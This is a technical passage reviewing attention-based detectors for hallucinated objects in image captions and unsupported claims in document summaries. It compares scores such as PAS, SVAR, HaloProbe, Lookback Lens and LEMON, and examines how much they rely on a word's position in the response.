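Surprisingly, PAS did better than the measures it replaces, which take more computation. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that averaging over a limited set of photographs makes those measures noisy. PAS may also benefit from partly measuring a word's position, because later words have a longer prefix to attend to and are more often hallucinated. On MiniGPT-4, however, the change in the word's score did better than PAS on both datasets.

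For the main comparison, three seven-billion-parameter models described 5,000 photographs from COCO and 5,823 from Pascal VOC, a collection with labels for 20 kinds of object. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Model and dataset | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 81.5 | 84.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Pascal VOC | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, COCO | 88.0 | 85.6 |
| MiniGPT-4, Pascal VOC | 84.5 | 85.4 |
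| Shikra, COCO | 71.9 | 84.5 |
| Shikra, Pascal VOC | 72.9 | 85.3 |
| Average | 80.3 | 85.0 |

Most of PAS's advantage comes from Shikra, where Jiang and colleagues had already found their score, SVAR, to be weak. On the other two models, PAS leads by less than one point on average, and SVAR does better on MiniGPT-4 with COCO.

The SVAR results also differ from those of Jiang and colleagues, who reported an AUROC of 74% for MiniGPT-4 on COCO, compared with 88% here. Both teams used the same request and had the model choose the most probable word at each step. Neither paper explains the gap, so AUROC values from different papers are a poor basis for ranking detectors, even when the model and dataset are the same.

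Both scores take little extra memory to compute. Running LLaVA-1.5-7B with either detector took 18 GB of graphics memory, compared with 16 GB for a detector that uses only the output probabilities and 30 GB for a method that applies the logit lens to the image tokens in every layer. PAS worked about equally well with four different ways of choosing the next word. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only whether objects exist and leave errors of attribute and relation to future work.

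### Spread and disagreement

SVAR doesn't measure where in the image the attention goes. If 0.12 of a word's attention goes to the image, the score is the same whether 0.10 falls on the oven and 0.02 on everything else, or the attention is spread evenly, with about 0.0002 on each of the 576 patches. Three teams in 2026 therefore measured how widely the attention spreads, assuming that an object actually in the image draws it to one place.

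The usual measure is again entropy, now calculated over the patches. Dividing each weight by the image's total share gives proportions p_i that add up to 1, and the normalised entropy is

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

The normalized entropy of the attention to the image is 0 if all of it falls on one patch and 1 if it is spread evenly. With four patches, proportions of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.42.

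Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, argue that adding up the attention misclassifies hallucinations when weak attention to many patches, or strong attention to an irrelevant one, produces a high total. Their Attention Dispersion Score first averages the heads and keeps the 10% of patches with the most attention. It joins neighbouring patches into groups and discards small groups as likely attention sinks. The total attention on the remaining groups is m, and the score is

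$$\text{ADS} = (1 - m) \cdot \hat{H}_{\text{background}}$$

where the entropy covers only the patches outside the top 10%. The score is low when large, connected regions hold much of the attention and the rest is concentrated too. One risk is that discarding small groups also removes attention to small real objects, such as a spoon.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated the score in every layer and trained a linear classifier on the results. The classifier's F1 score on object words in COCO captions was 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.73 for two newer models, InternVL-2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their full detector also compares each word's hidden state with those of the patches, and reached up to 90% accuracy.

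Entropy over patches depends on the size of the object. If a refrigerator covers 100 of the 576 patches and the model attends evenly to all of them, the normalised entropy is 0.72, although the model is attending to a single object. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, avoid this by using a second model to label each patch with the kind of thing it shows. They add up the attention for each kind and calculate the entropy over kinds, which would be 0 for the refrigerator. They then combine spread with amount:

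$$R = M \, (1 - \text{SAE})$$

M is the image's share of the attention and SAE is the normalised entropy over kinds. If M is 0.12, R is 0.096 when SAE is 0.2 and 0.024 when SAE is 0.8. A low R triggers the warning. The drawback is that the monitor now needs a second model to process every photograph. If that model can recognise microwaves, its labels already show whether the kitchen has one, without any attention data.

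Spread can also come from disagreement between heads. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, measure disagreement as the average KL divergence between each head's proportions and the mean over all heads:

$$D = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{(h)} \log \frac{p_i^{(h)}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

Suppose the oven and the sink each cover one patch, and one head attends only to the oven and another only to the sink. Each head is focused, but their average is split evenly between the two patches and has an entropy of log 2 (0.69) before normalising. If both heads divide their attention evenly between the oven and the sink, the average has the same entropy, but D is 0. The entropy of the averaged map equals the average entropy of the heads plus D. Scores that average the heads first, such as the Attention Dispersion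 Score, therefore combine the spread within heads with the disagreement between them. Song and colleagues calculate the entropy for each head separately, so their score does not measure disagreement.

Li and colleagues averaged attention across heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that its entropy was higher for hallucinated words than for real ones. Jiang and colleagues had already seen heads disagree in individual captions. In one, all the heads attended to the bus when the model wrote "bus", but they attended to different objects when it wrote "people", though there were no people in the photograph.

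The heads also disagreed more when the model's predictions were less certain, for both real and hallucinated words. Disagreement may therefore indicate that a word is hard to predict, whether or not it is true. If a model confidently writes "microwave" out of habit, its heads might disagree very little.

Hallucinations do not always scatter attention. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model's attention for a hallucinated "bowl" converges on specific regions in layers 20 to 27, as it does for a real "chair". This doesn't necessarily contradict the entropy results, since Nguyen and colleagues found the clearest differences in early and middle layers, and Song and colleagues found them in middle layers. A monitor could catch words like "bowl" by also checking what the attended regions show.

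### Learning the pattern from examples

A learned detector can use the heads separately instead of averaging them. Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the image share of each head in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The network's AUROC was 90%, compared with 74% for the sum. The choice of layers also mattered less, with AUROCs of 90% for layers 0 to 4 and 84% for layers 27 to 31.

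*VADE* (Prabhakaran, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gain from training, using M-HalDetect, a dataset in which human annotators marked the inaccurate segments of detailed image descriptions. Simple averages of attention had an AUPRC of only 27 to 38%, compared with 23.7% for guessing. One problem is that many words don't need the image. Roughly 30 to 40% of the tokens with the least attention to the image were prepositions, suffixes, punctuation and the like. Tests that score only object words avoid this problem, but a monitor for whole descriptions has to deal with it.

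VADE keeps nearly all of the attention data. For every image token and every earlier text token, it lists the pre-softmax attention from the current position in all heads and layers, which comes to 1,024 numbers per token in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A small transformer processes these lists as a sequence and outputs the probability of a hallucination. The AUPRC on M-HalDetect was between 73.7 and 84.7% for four models. On ViGoR, another set of annotated descriptions, which was not used for training, it was between 66.8 and 72.5%, compared with 25.2% for guessing.

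Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the sequence model. Prabhakaran and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier that received only each head's average attention to the image and to the text. Its AUPRC on M-HalDetect averaged about 75% across the four models, compared with 79% for VADE and 35% for the best untrained attention score.

The descriptions in M-HalDetect are fixed, so all four models processed the same text instead of writing their own. Testing a detector this way can show that a model's attention differs on false statements, but not that it differs in the same way when the model writes the false statements itself.

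Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, suggest why examining heads separately is so useful. They calculate how each head divides its attention between the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the caption prefix. In both models they analysed in detail, no single measure had a consistent meaning. More attention to the image could indicate a hallucination in one head and a correct word in another, and the overall relationship between image attention and hallucination reversed between captions and yes-or-no questions. When they sorted LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinations into three groups, one had unusually high attention to the image, another had unusually low attention to it, and the third had unusually high attention to the prefix. SVAR would tend to miss the first group.

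Their method treats each head's average behaviour on correct words as its normal role. If π is the head's current share for a source, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that share over correct words, the deviation is

$$r = \frac{\pi - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For example, one head might normally give the image a share of 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. At the word "microwave", the first gives 0.20 and the second 0.16. These are large deviations, of −2 and +3 standard deviations, but the average share only falls from 0.20 to 0.18, so a detector that averages the heads would hardly register the change.

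The final detector converts the four shares into three ratios, because the shares must add up to 1 and so only three are independent. It then fits one coefficient to each deviation, or 3,072 coefficients for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its AUROC averaged 93.2% over six models and four benchmarks, with about 97% on the two benchmarks with yes-or-no questions and 89.5% on the two with descriptions. On object words in COCO captions, it ranged from 92.9 to 97.0%. Wang, Jin and colleagues inserted some of the answers to the yes-or-no questions themselves, so some of the wrong answers were not the model's own.

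Keeping the heads separate mattered more than using the deviations. On COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging the heads within each layer gave an AUROC of 82.7%, and keeping them separate raised it to 92.6%. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation left it at 92.6%, and the ratios raised it only to 93.1%. This is expected because a linear classifier can adjust its coefficients to compensate for a fixed shift or rescaling. The idea of a normal role helps people interpret the result, but the detector works about as well without it.

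A trained classifier can use anything that separates the two groups of words, including how late a word comes in the caption. Wang, Jin and colleagues note that they can't tell from their evidence whether the deviations cause hallucinations or result from them. Each coefficient applies to one attention head in one model, so every new model needs its own labelled examples, although a few hundred per class were enough to recover most of the performance.

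## Do these detectors read the image or the word's place in the caption?

A head's attention weights add up to 1, so as the caption gets longer, the part already written tends to take attention away from everything else, whatever the photograph shows. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over LLaVA's 576 image tokens, 40 instruction tokens and the caption so far. After 10 caption tokens, the caption gets 10/626 of the attention, or 1.6%, and the image gets 92%. After 90 tokens, the caption gets 90/706, or 12.7%, and the image gets 82%.

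This head ignores the content of every token, but it would still work as a hallucination detector, because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) splits 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into separate claims. In the first claim, 4.1% of the object words were hallucinated, compared with 17.9% in the fourth and later claims. Any score that rises steadily through the caption will therefore tend to be higher for hallucinated words.

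If attention were spread evenly, the prefix's share would rise with every token, and the shares of the image, the instructions and the start-of-sequence token would fall. Detectors using any of the four shares would rank the words in the same order and have the same AUROC. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues found something close to this in the first layer, which their Prelim Attention Score (PAS) uses by default. The table gives the AUROC in percent on COCO captions.

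| Attention to | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption prefix | 84.2 | 85.6 | 84.5 |
| Instructions | 83.9 | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| Image | 84.1 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Start-of-sequence token | 83.1 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

The start-of-sequence token contains no information about the photograph or the caption, yet on LLaVA attention to it scores only about one point lower than attention to the prefix. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes the scores correlate. They still consider prefix attention a distinct signal, because it averages 84.8% over the three models and image attention averages 82.1%. Nearly all of that difference comes from Shikra; on the other two models the results are within 0.3 points of each other, as one would expect if both mostly measured position. They did not compare PAS with position itself.

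Using the first layer makes this explanation more plausible. The hidden state of "microwave" entering that layer contains no information from the photograph or the other words, so its query depends only on the word and its position. The query can still match some image tokens better than others, but it can't reflect anything the model has computed about the scene.

Adjusting for prefix length can even reverse the comparison between real and hallucinated objects. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *AdaIAT*, collected about 22,000 real and 9,500 hallucinated object words from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. They divided the attention to the prefix by the number of tokens in it, and found that attention per token was typically 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for real objects as for hallucinated ones. PAS uses the total, which is higher for hallucinated objects. Both results can be true. For example, if total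 attention is 0.10 over a prefix of 20 tokens for a real object and 0.20 over a prefix of 80 for a hallucinated one, the hallucinated object has twice the total but half as much per token. *AdaIAT* treats low attention per token as a warning sign, so it could flag the same late word that PAS flags for high total attention.

### The pattern at a fixed position

Researchers need to compare words at the same position in the response to test whether attention to the image separates real from hallucinated objects, but many don't. Li and colleagues, for example, found that hallucinated words cluster late in the response, where attention to the image is low, and concluded that fading attention indicates hallucination.

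Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *HaloProbe*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 COCO photographs. They averaged the attention to the 20 most-attended image tokens over all heads in layers 5 to 18, the same layers that Jiang and colleagues used for their Summed Visual Attention Ratio (SVAR). Across all positions combined, attention to the image was higher for correct objects than for hallucinated ones, as Jiang and colleagues had reported. At most individual positions, however, it was as high or higher for hallucinated objects.

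This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Some invented numbers show how it arises:

| | Image attention, early words | Image attention, late words | Share of words that come early | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.15 | 80% | 0.27 |
| Hallucinated objects | 0.32 | 0.17 | 20% | 0.20 |

In this example, attention to the image is 0.02 higher when the model names a hallucinated object than when it names a real one, both early and late in the caption. The average for hallucinated objects is still 0.07 lower because most of them come late, when attention to the image is lower for every word. A detector that flags low attention would catch many of the hallucinations, but only because it flags late words. Among words at the same position, it would do slightly worse than guessing.

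Repeated mentions complicate the comparison further. A caption might introduce an oven and later mention that a towel hangs from the oven. Zohrabi and colleagues found that the model attends more to the image at an object's first mention than at later ones, even when the object is hallucinated. Captions repeat real objects more often, so later mentions lower the average for real objects. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, most of the difference disappeared. The higher average for hallucinated objects therefore comes mostly from position and repetition. With both held fixed, average attention to the image in these layers is a weak indicator of whether an object is real.

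Attention to the image fell quickly as the caption went on in the first ten layers, but stayed fairly stable in the last ten, where hallucinated objects sometimes received more of it than real ones. That stability may explain why Wang and colleagues found similar amounts of image attention for real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27. If attention in those layers hardly depends on position, hallucinated objects can't receive less of it just because they appear later in the caption.

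### Position as a detector

Chen and colleagues measured how well position works on its own. Their baseline uses only the token position where an object word starts in the caption, without using the photograph or the meaning of the text. They compared it with seven detectors on six models, using 5,000 COCO photographs. They counted only the first mention of each object, so repetition can't affect the results.

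Two of the detectors use only the model's output probabilities. One scores how improbable the chosen word was, and the other measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. The other five use the model's internals. Internal Confidence applies the logit lens to the image tokens and checks whether any of them translates into the object word. Contextual Lens compares the word's hidden state with those of the image tokens. Global-Local Similarity (GLSim) makes the same comparison with the image tokens most relevant to the word, and also compares the word with the end of the prompt. The last two are SVAR and PAS.

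Position had an average AUROC of 79.7%. Only the two attention scores did better, with 81.3% for SVAR and 81.2% for PAS. GLSim reached 79.5%, and the other four were between 70.3 and 76.2%. Dividing position by the length of the caption raised its AUROC to 80.5%, though a monitor can't do this while the model is still writing. The averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | SVAR | PAS | Position | SVAR minus position |
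|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 81.4 | 83.4 | 83.2 | −1.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81.1 | 84.0 | 83.4 | −2.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 88.7 | 89.1 | 88.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3 | 77.1 | 73.9 | +5.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 81.0 | 78.8 | 77.0 | +4.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.2 | 74.9 | 72.2 | +4.0 |

On the first three models, which all build on the language model Vicuna, the attention weights are about as useful as the word's position in the caption. On the three newer models, both attention scores beat position. However, Chen and colleagues chose the layers for these models by trying different settings on 500 labelled photographs, which gives the attention scores an advantage, since using position requires no such tuning.

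Detectors for text-only models have a similar problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that response length often predicts hallucinations at least as well as more sophisticated detectors do.

On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the rank correlation with a word's position in the caption was at least 0.70 for SVAR, PAS, GLSim and Contextual Lens. It was at most 0.43 for Internal Confidence and the two detectors based on output probabilities. Similar AUROCs alone wouldn't prove that two detectors use the same information, since each might catch different errors.

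### Removing the earlier sentences

To test whether the detectors depend on position, Chen and colleagues moved words earlier in the caption. They chose objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, deleted every sentence before that one, and recalculated the scores. Deleting sentences also removes their content, so in a second version they instead replaced each earlier sentence with one of similar length that would fit almost any photograph, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." A detector that uses only position should give a much lower score after the deletion and about the same score after the replacement.

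If deleting the sentences lowers a score by 1.00 and replacing them lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for the other 0.93, or 93% of the drop. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position's share was 93% for SVAR, 98% for PAS, 67% for GLSim and about 20% for Contextual Lens. Internal Confidence doesn't change at all, because it uses only the image tokens, which come before the caption.

These percentages describe the change after a deletion, so they don't mean that 93% of SVAR's accuracy comes from position. For PAS, the result also follows partly from the definition, since deleting most of the prefix leaves fewer tokens to attend to. On the three newer models, deleting the sentences changed the scores less, though SVAR and PAS still tracked position more than content.

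A score that follows position could still be measuring something real, because the photograph may matter less later in a response. *NoLan* (2026) has some evidence that it does. The paper compares LLaVA-1.5-7B's next-token predictions with and without the photograph, and the average difference (KL divergence) fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, though unevenly. This comparison covers only the beginning of a response and doesn't separate object words from other words. Even if the photograph's influence does decline on average, a monitor has to identify which of two late words is wrong, and it can't do that from their positions.

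### Taking the photograph away

The blank-image test checks more directly whether a detector uses the photograph. Chen and colleagues gave the model a plain grey image with the caption it had written for the real photograph, then recalculated every detector's scores and compared them with the original labels. A detector that depends on the photograph should do no better than chance on this test.

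Internal Confidence and the two detectors based on output probabilities dropped to about that level or below. GLSim and Contextual Lens stayed slightly above it on most models. On both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, SVAR and PAS did almost as well with the grey image as with the photograph.

The test shows that these detectors could rank words by how suspicious they were from the caption alone, without the photograph. The attention weights may still have changed with the grey image, because AUPRC, the measure in this test, depends only on the order of the scores. If the grey image raised every word's suspicion score by the same amount, the AUPRC would not change.

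Some newer models were exceptions. SVAR performed worse without the photograph on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as did PAS on InternVL2, so the attention scores in these cases contain some information from the image. This improvement may not persist in later versions, since SVAR was less sensitive to the photograph on Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL.

Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort hallucinations into language-based errors, which the model still predicted without the photograph, and image-sensitive errors. On LLaVA-1.5-13B's language-based errors, all five detectors that use the model's internals beat the two that use output probabilities by 12 to 24 points of AUPRC. On image-sensitive errors, those five had no consistent advantage, and some were up to 11 points behind. An attention monitor is therefore more likely to catch a hallucinated microwave that came from language patterns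 than one prompted by a cupboard's dark glass door.

### When hallucinations come early

Position predicts hallucinations only as long as they come late in the caption. Chen and colleagues suggest that they usually do because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and leave smaller, harder-to-recognise ones for the end. They reversed this order by asking the models to begin with the smallest or least obvious things in the picture. A blind user who already knows the main objects might reasonably ask for this.

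LLaVA-1.5-13B then hallucinated much earlier in its captions. For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues looked mainly at objects that appeared in both the original and new captions for a photograph. SVAR and PAS fell almost to chance, below the three detectors that compare words with the content of the image. The drop was also large on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, and smaller on the three newer models. But asking for the most obvious objects first left position about as good a detector as before, with an average AUROC of 80.9%.

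Other ordinary changes also make hallucinations appear earlier. In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) found this when they cropped photographs to the central third and, in a separate test, when they added two sentences about the photograph to the prompt and asked for further details. Their explanation is that a model with fewer recognisable objects left to describe runs out sooner, then fills the rest of its description with plausible guesses.

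A threshold that works for whole photographs could therefore fail on cropped ones. If the model has named all the real objects after 30 tokens instead of 70, an invented microwave at token 35 would have a short prefix and a PAS typical of a real object. Zheng and colleagues did not test PAS or SVAR, so the size of this effect is unknown.

*HalluCXR* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that interpret chest X-rays. The length of a response alone predicted whether it contained a hallucination, with an AUROC of 78%. On targeted questions, where all the answers are short, the AUROC fell to 45%, slightly worse than guessing.

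### What attention adds to position

A detector that correlates with position may still contain other information. To look for it, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on position and then added the detectors in groups. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the AUPRC changed as follows:

| Information available to the classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 51% |
| + SVAR and PAS | 53% |
| + GLSim and Contextual Lens | 61% |
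| + Internal Confidence | 66% |
| + both output-probability detectors | 71% |

The two attention scores added almost nothing. The output-probability detectors are weak on their own but added five points at the end, so they must catch errors that the others miss. On Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, however, adding SVAR and PAS to position improved the result substantially.

Attention's advantage over position on these three models also looks larger in AUPRC than in AUROC. SVAR beat position by 13 points on Qwen3-VL, 11 on InternVL2 and 6.5 on Gemma 4.

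The clearest evidence that attention can carry information beyond position comes from Objects365, a second collection of labelled photographs. In Qwen3-VL's captions for these photographs, hallucinated objects did not reliably come later than real ones, and position had an AUROC of only 56.8%. SVAR still reached 71.5%, so most of its ability to detect hallucinations can't have come from position. But on the same photographs, SVAR was slightly worse than position on both LLaVA models.

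Attention doesn't become steadily more informative in newer versions of the models. On COCO, SVAR's lead in AUROC fell from 5.4 points on Qwen3-VL to 0.4 on Qwen3.5-9B, and from 4.0 points on InternVL2 to 1.1 on InternVL3.5-8B. Its lead in AUPRC was still 5 to 6 points on both newer versions. All eight models are small and open, so these results don't show how attention behaves in the largest commercial models. For now, anyone using such a monitor has to compare it with position on their own model and task.

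### Separating position from internal signals

Chen and colleagues left out detectors that need training. Such a detector can keep the attention heads separate, which may help because averaging over heads may hide the useful information. But a word's position in the caption is much easier to learn than a pattern across a thousand heads, so a trained detector may rely on position instead.

Zohrabi and colleagues designed HaloProbe to avoid this. It divides the evidence about each object word into two parts. The caption statistics, c, are the word's position, how often the object has been mentioned and whether this is the first mention. The internal signals, s, describe each head's attention to the 20 most-attended image tokens at the current step and the next. They also include three measures of the model's confidence in its output. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the internal signals total 4,099 numbers.

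Bayes' rule gives the odds that the object is correct:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s, c)}{P(\text{hallucinated} \mid s, c)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{correct}, c)}{P(s \mid \text{hallucinated}, c)} \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid c)}{P(\text{hallucinated} \mid c)}$$

The last factor is the odds that a word is correct, given its caption statistics alone. A small network estimates the corresponding probability, g, using captions as the model normally writes them, and the odds are g/(1 − g).

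The first factor on the right measures how much better the internal signals fit a correct word than a hallucinated one with the same caption statistics. A second network estimates it from rebalanced training data, in which half the words with any given caption statistics are correct and half are hallucinated. Position no longer predicts the answer in these data, so the network has to use the internal signals. If f is its estimated probability that the word is correct, its odds are f/(1 − f). The last factor in Bayes' rule is 1 in balanced data, so these odds equal the first factor. Multiplying the two gives

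$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid s, c)}{P(\text{hallucinated} \mid s, c)} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{g}{1-g}$$

and converting the odds back to a probability gives HaloProbe's final formula:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid s, c) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

For example, suppose the internal signals at "microwave" look suspicious, with f = 0.2. If the word comes late in the caption, where 70% of such words are correct, the probability that it is correct is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.24), or 37%. If it comes early, where 95% are correct, the probability is 0.19/(0.19 + 0.04), or 83%. The same internal evidence therefore raises an alarm late in the caption but not early. Using the word's position is sensible for catching as many errors as possible, but f alone shows what the model's internals indicate.

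HaloProbe's AUROC on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 93.5%. Zohrabi and colleagues then replaced parts of the input with random noise:

| Information available to HaloProbe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 93.5% |
| Everything except attention | 82.8% |
| Internal signals only | 92.1% |
| Caption statistics only | 81.7% |

Attention contributes far more here than in the averaged scores. The 92.1% for internal signals alone could still depend on position, because the attention of individual heads also changes as the caption grows and so carries information about position. A better test uses words that Zohrabi and colleagues balanced by position, which makes position useless as a cue. On these words, the network that estimates f had an AUROC of 87.7%, compared with 92.3% on ordinary test words, so position explains only a small part of its performance.

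Zohrabi and colleagues did not repeat the test with a blank image, so it is less clear what the heads respond to. The pattern across heads might depend on the photograph, but it might also depend on which object the word names, and models hallucinate some kinds of object more often than others.

HaloProbe also performs poorly when a word's position is misleading. Zohrabi and colleagues selected hallucinated words from tokens 10 to 30 and correct words from tokens 110 to 130, which is unusually late because the average caption has about 91 tokens. HaloProbe classified 62.3% of these words correctly, compared with 52.7% for a network trained in the usual way and about 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty comes from the formula, in which g makes early hallucinations look correct because most early object words are correct.

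## Does the method work for summaries and answers drawn from documents?

When a language model summarises an article, the article takes the place of the photograph, and the summary so far that of the caption prefix. The model may still write something the article doesn't support, which Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, call a contextual hallucination. Their detector compares attention to the source with attention to the model's own words, and many later text detectors build on it or use it as a baseline.

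### The lookback ratio

For each head, Lookback Lens calculates the average attention per token on the N tokens of the prompt, which contains the article, and on the t − 1 tokens that the model has already written. The lookback ratio is the first average divided by the sum of both:

$$A_{\text{context}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j \in \text{response}} \alpha_j, \qquad \text{LR} = \frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$$

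The Prelim Attention Score for captions uses the total weight on the prefix, and that total tends to grow with every word. The lookback ratio uses averages, so a head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.5 no matter how long the response is.

Suppose an article reports that a swimming pool has closed for repairs, without giving a reopening date, and the prompt is 400 tokens long. The model's summary includes the sentence "It reopens in June", treated here as four tokens. Just before "June", the summary has 20 tokens, and one head gives 0.80 of its attention to the prompt and 0.20 to the summary. That is 0.002 per prompt token and 0.010 per summary token, so the ratio is 0.002/0.012, or 0.17. If the ratios for the other three tokens are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, the head's average for the sentence is 0.25.

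A linear classifier then combines the averages of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. If there were only two heads, with averages of 0.25 and 0.60 and coefficients of 4 and −3, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.60 = −0.8, which the logistic function converts to a 31% probability that the sentence is correct. The second coefficient is negative because, for some heads, more attention to the model's own text is associated with true statements. Both kinds of head help the classifier. On summaries, it reached an AUROC of 75.4% using the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, 74.4% using the 100 with the most negative, and 85.3% using all heads.

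To get training labels, Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2-7B write 1,000 summaries of news articles and 2,655 answers to questions about supplied passages. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, marked the unsupported parts. It found errors in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers. Its judgements agreed with human ones 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries.

The table compares Lookback Lens with the best of three classifiers that use the model's hidden states at a single layer. The figures are AUROC in percent.

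| Training and test material | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to summaries, marked spans | 85.3 | 83.6 |
| Summaries to answers, marked spans | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Answers to summaries, eight-token windows | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| Summaries to answers, eight-token windows | 66.0 | 59.4 |
| Answers to answers, eight-token windows | 87.1 | 97.4 |

The two methods are about equally good on marked spans. But these spans begin and end where GPT-4o marked the errors, and a monitor wouldn't have those boundaries in advance. It has to score fixed windows, which can mix true and false words. On these windows, Lookback Lens transfers better to a new task than the hidden-state classifiers, but its 66% is only moderately better than guessing. The hidden-state classifiers do much better when the task stays the same, so there is little reason to prefer attention for monitoring a single task.

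Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide the model's writing. The model drafted eight candidates for the next eight tokens, the detector scored them, and the model continued from the highest-scoring one. On 1,000 news articles from XSum, this cut the number of hallucinated summaries from 510 to 414. GPT-4o had labelled the detector's training data and also judged these summaries, so its errors may have inflated the improvement slightly. A classifier that compares only the text of the article and summary did about as well (410 hallucinated summaries), though it was trained on about 731,000 examples.

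### Why the same head means different things in different models

Lookback Lens needs new labels for every model, or a way to map one model's attention heads onto another's. Chuang and colleagues tried such a mapping between Llama-2-13B and a smaller model. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear formula that predicts the smaller model's ratios from the larger one's. A classifier trained on the smaller model's answers then reached 73.5% on marked spans of summaries, compared with 84.0% for one trained on the larger model's answers.

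*LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) shows why some translation between models is necessary. Its example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of summaries, answers and business descriptions with marked hallucinations. A restaurant's record lists it as closed on Mondays, but both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B wrote that it was open from Monday to Sunday. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, so their lookback ratios at "Sunday" could be compared head by head, and the correlation was 0.04. Head 13 in layer 30, for example, had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral. Across 104 hallucinated words that the two models shared, the correlation averaged 0.07 and never exceeded 0.19.

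A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, and the order of addition doesn't matter. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their matrices, therefore doesn't change the model's output. This makes a head's number an arbitrary label, so there is no reason to expect similar heads to be in the same place in two separately trained models.

LEMON is a network whose score doesn't depend on the order of the heads. The version that did better on documents applies the same small network to every head in every layer and averages the results at the end. This keeps information that averaging the attention weights first would lose. Suppose two heads have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in one case, and 0.5 and 0.5 in another. The average weight is 0.5 in both cases. If the network squares each weight before averaging, the averages are 0.41 and 0.25, and swapping the heads doesn't change either one.

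LEMON represents the response as a graph. Each node is a window of eight tokens, and each link to an earlier node carries the attention weights of all heads. A node combines the information from the nodes it links to, and a small transformer then passes information along the sequence, separately for each head. LEMON merges the whole prompt into a single node, so it can't identify which passage a statement draws on. It also drops attention weights below 0.1, so it probably misses most of the attention that heads spread thinly over a long document.

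### How well LEMON transfers

In the main test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained each detector on five models and tested it on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The table gives the average AUROC in percent. CHARM is an earlier detector that also uses an attention graph, but it depends on the order of the heads. The detector in the second row matches heads between models by their average lookback ratios.

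| Detector | Summaries | Answers | Business descriptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 51.7 | 53.5 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 56.7 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 57.1 |
| CHARM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Token probability | 61.3 | 58.1 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| LEMON | 66.1 | 76.1 | 66.0 | 69.4 |

Without matched heads, Lookback Lens is about as good as guessing on an unseen model. LEMON transfers, but its scores on summaries are modest, at 62 to 71%. On answers, it reached 81 to 85% for the three models whose responses had human labels, but only 68 to 69% for the three whose responses were labelled by a language model. An audit found that the language model often flagged statements that the source supported, so some of the gap may come from bad labels.

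LEMON also led on questions that ten other models answered from memory, without a document, averaging 67.7% compared with 53.8% for token probability. Including these ten models and a test on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), the evaluation covers 16 models and six datasets.

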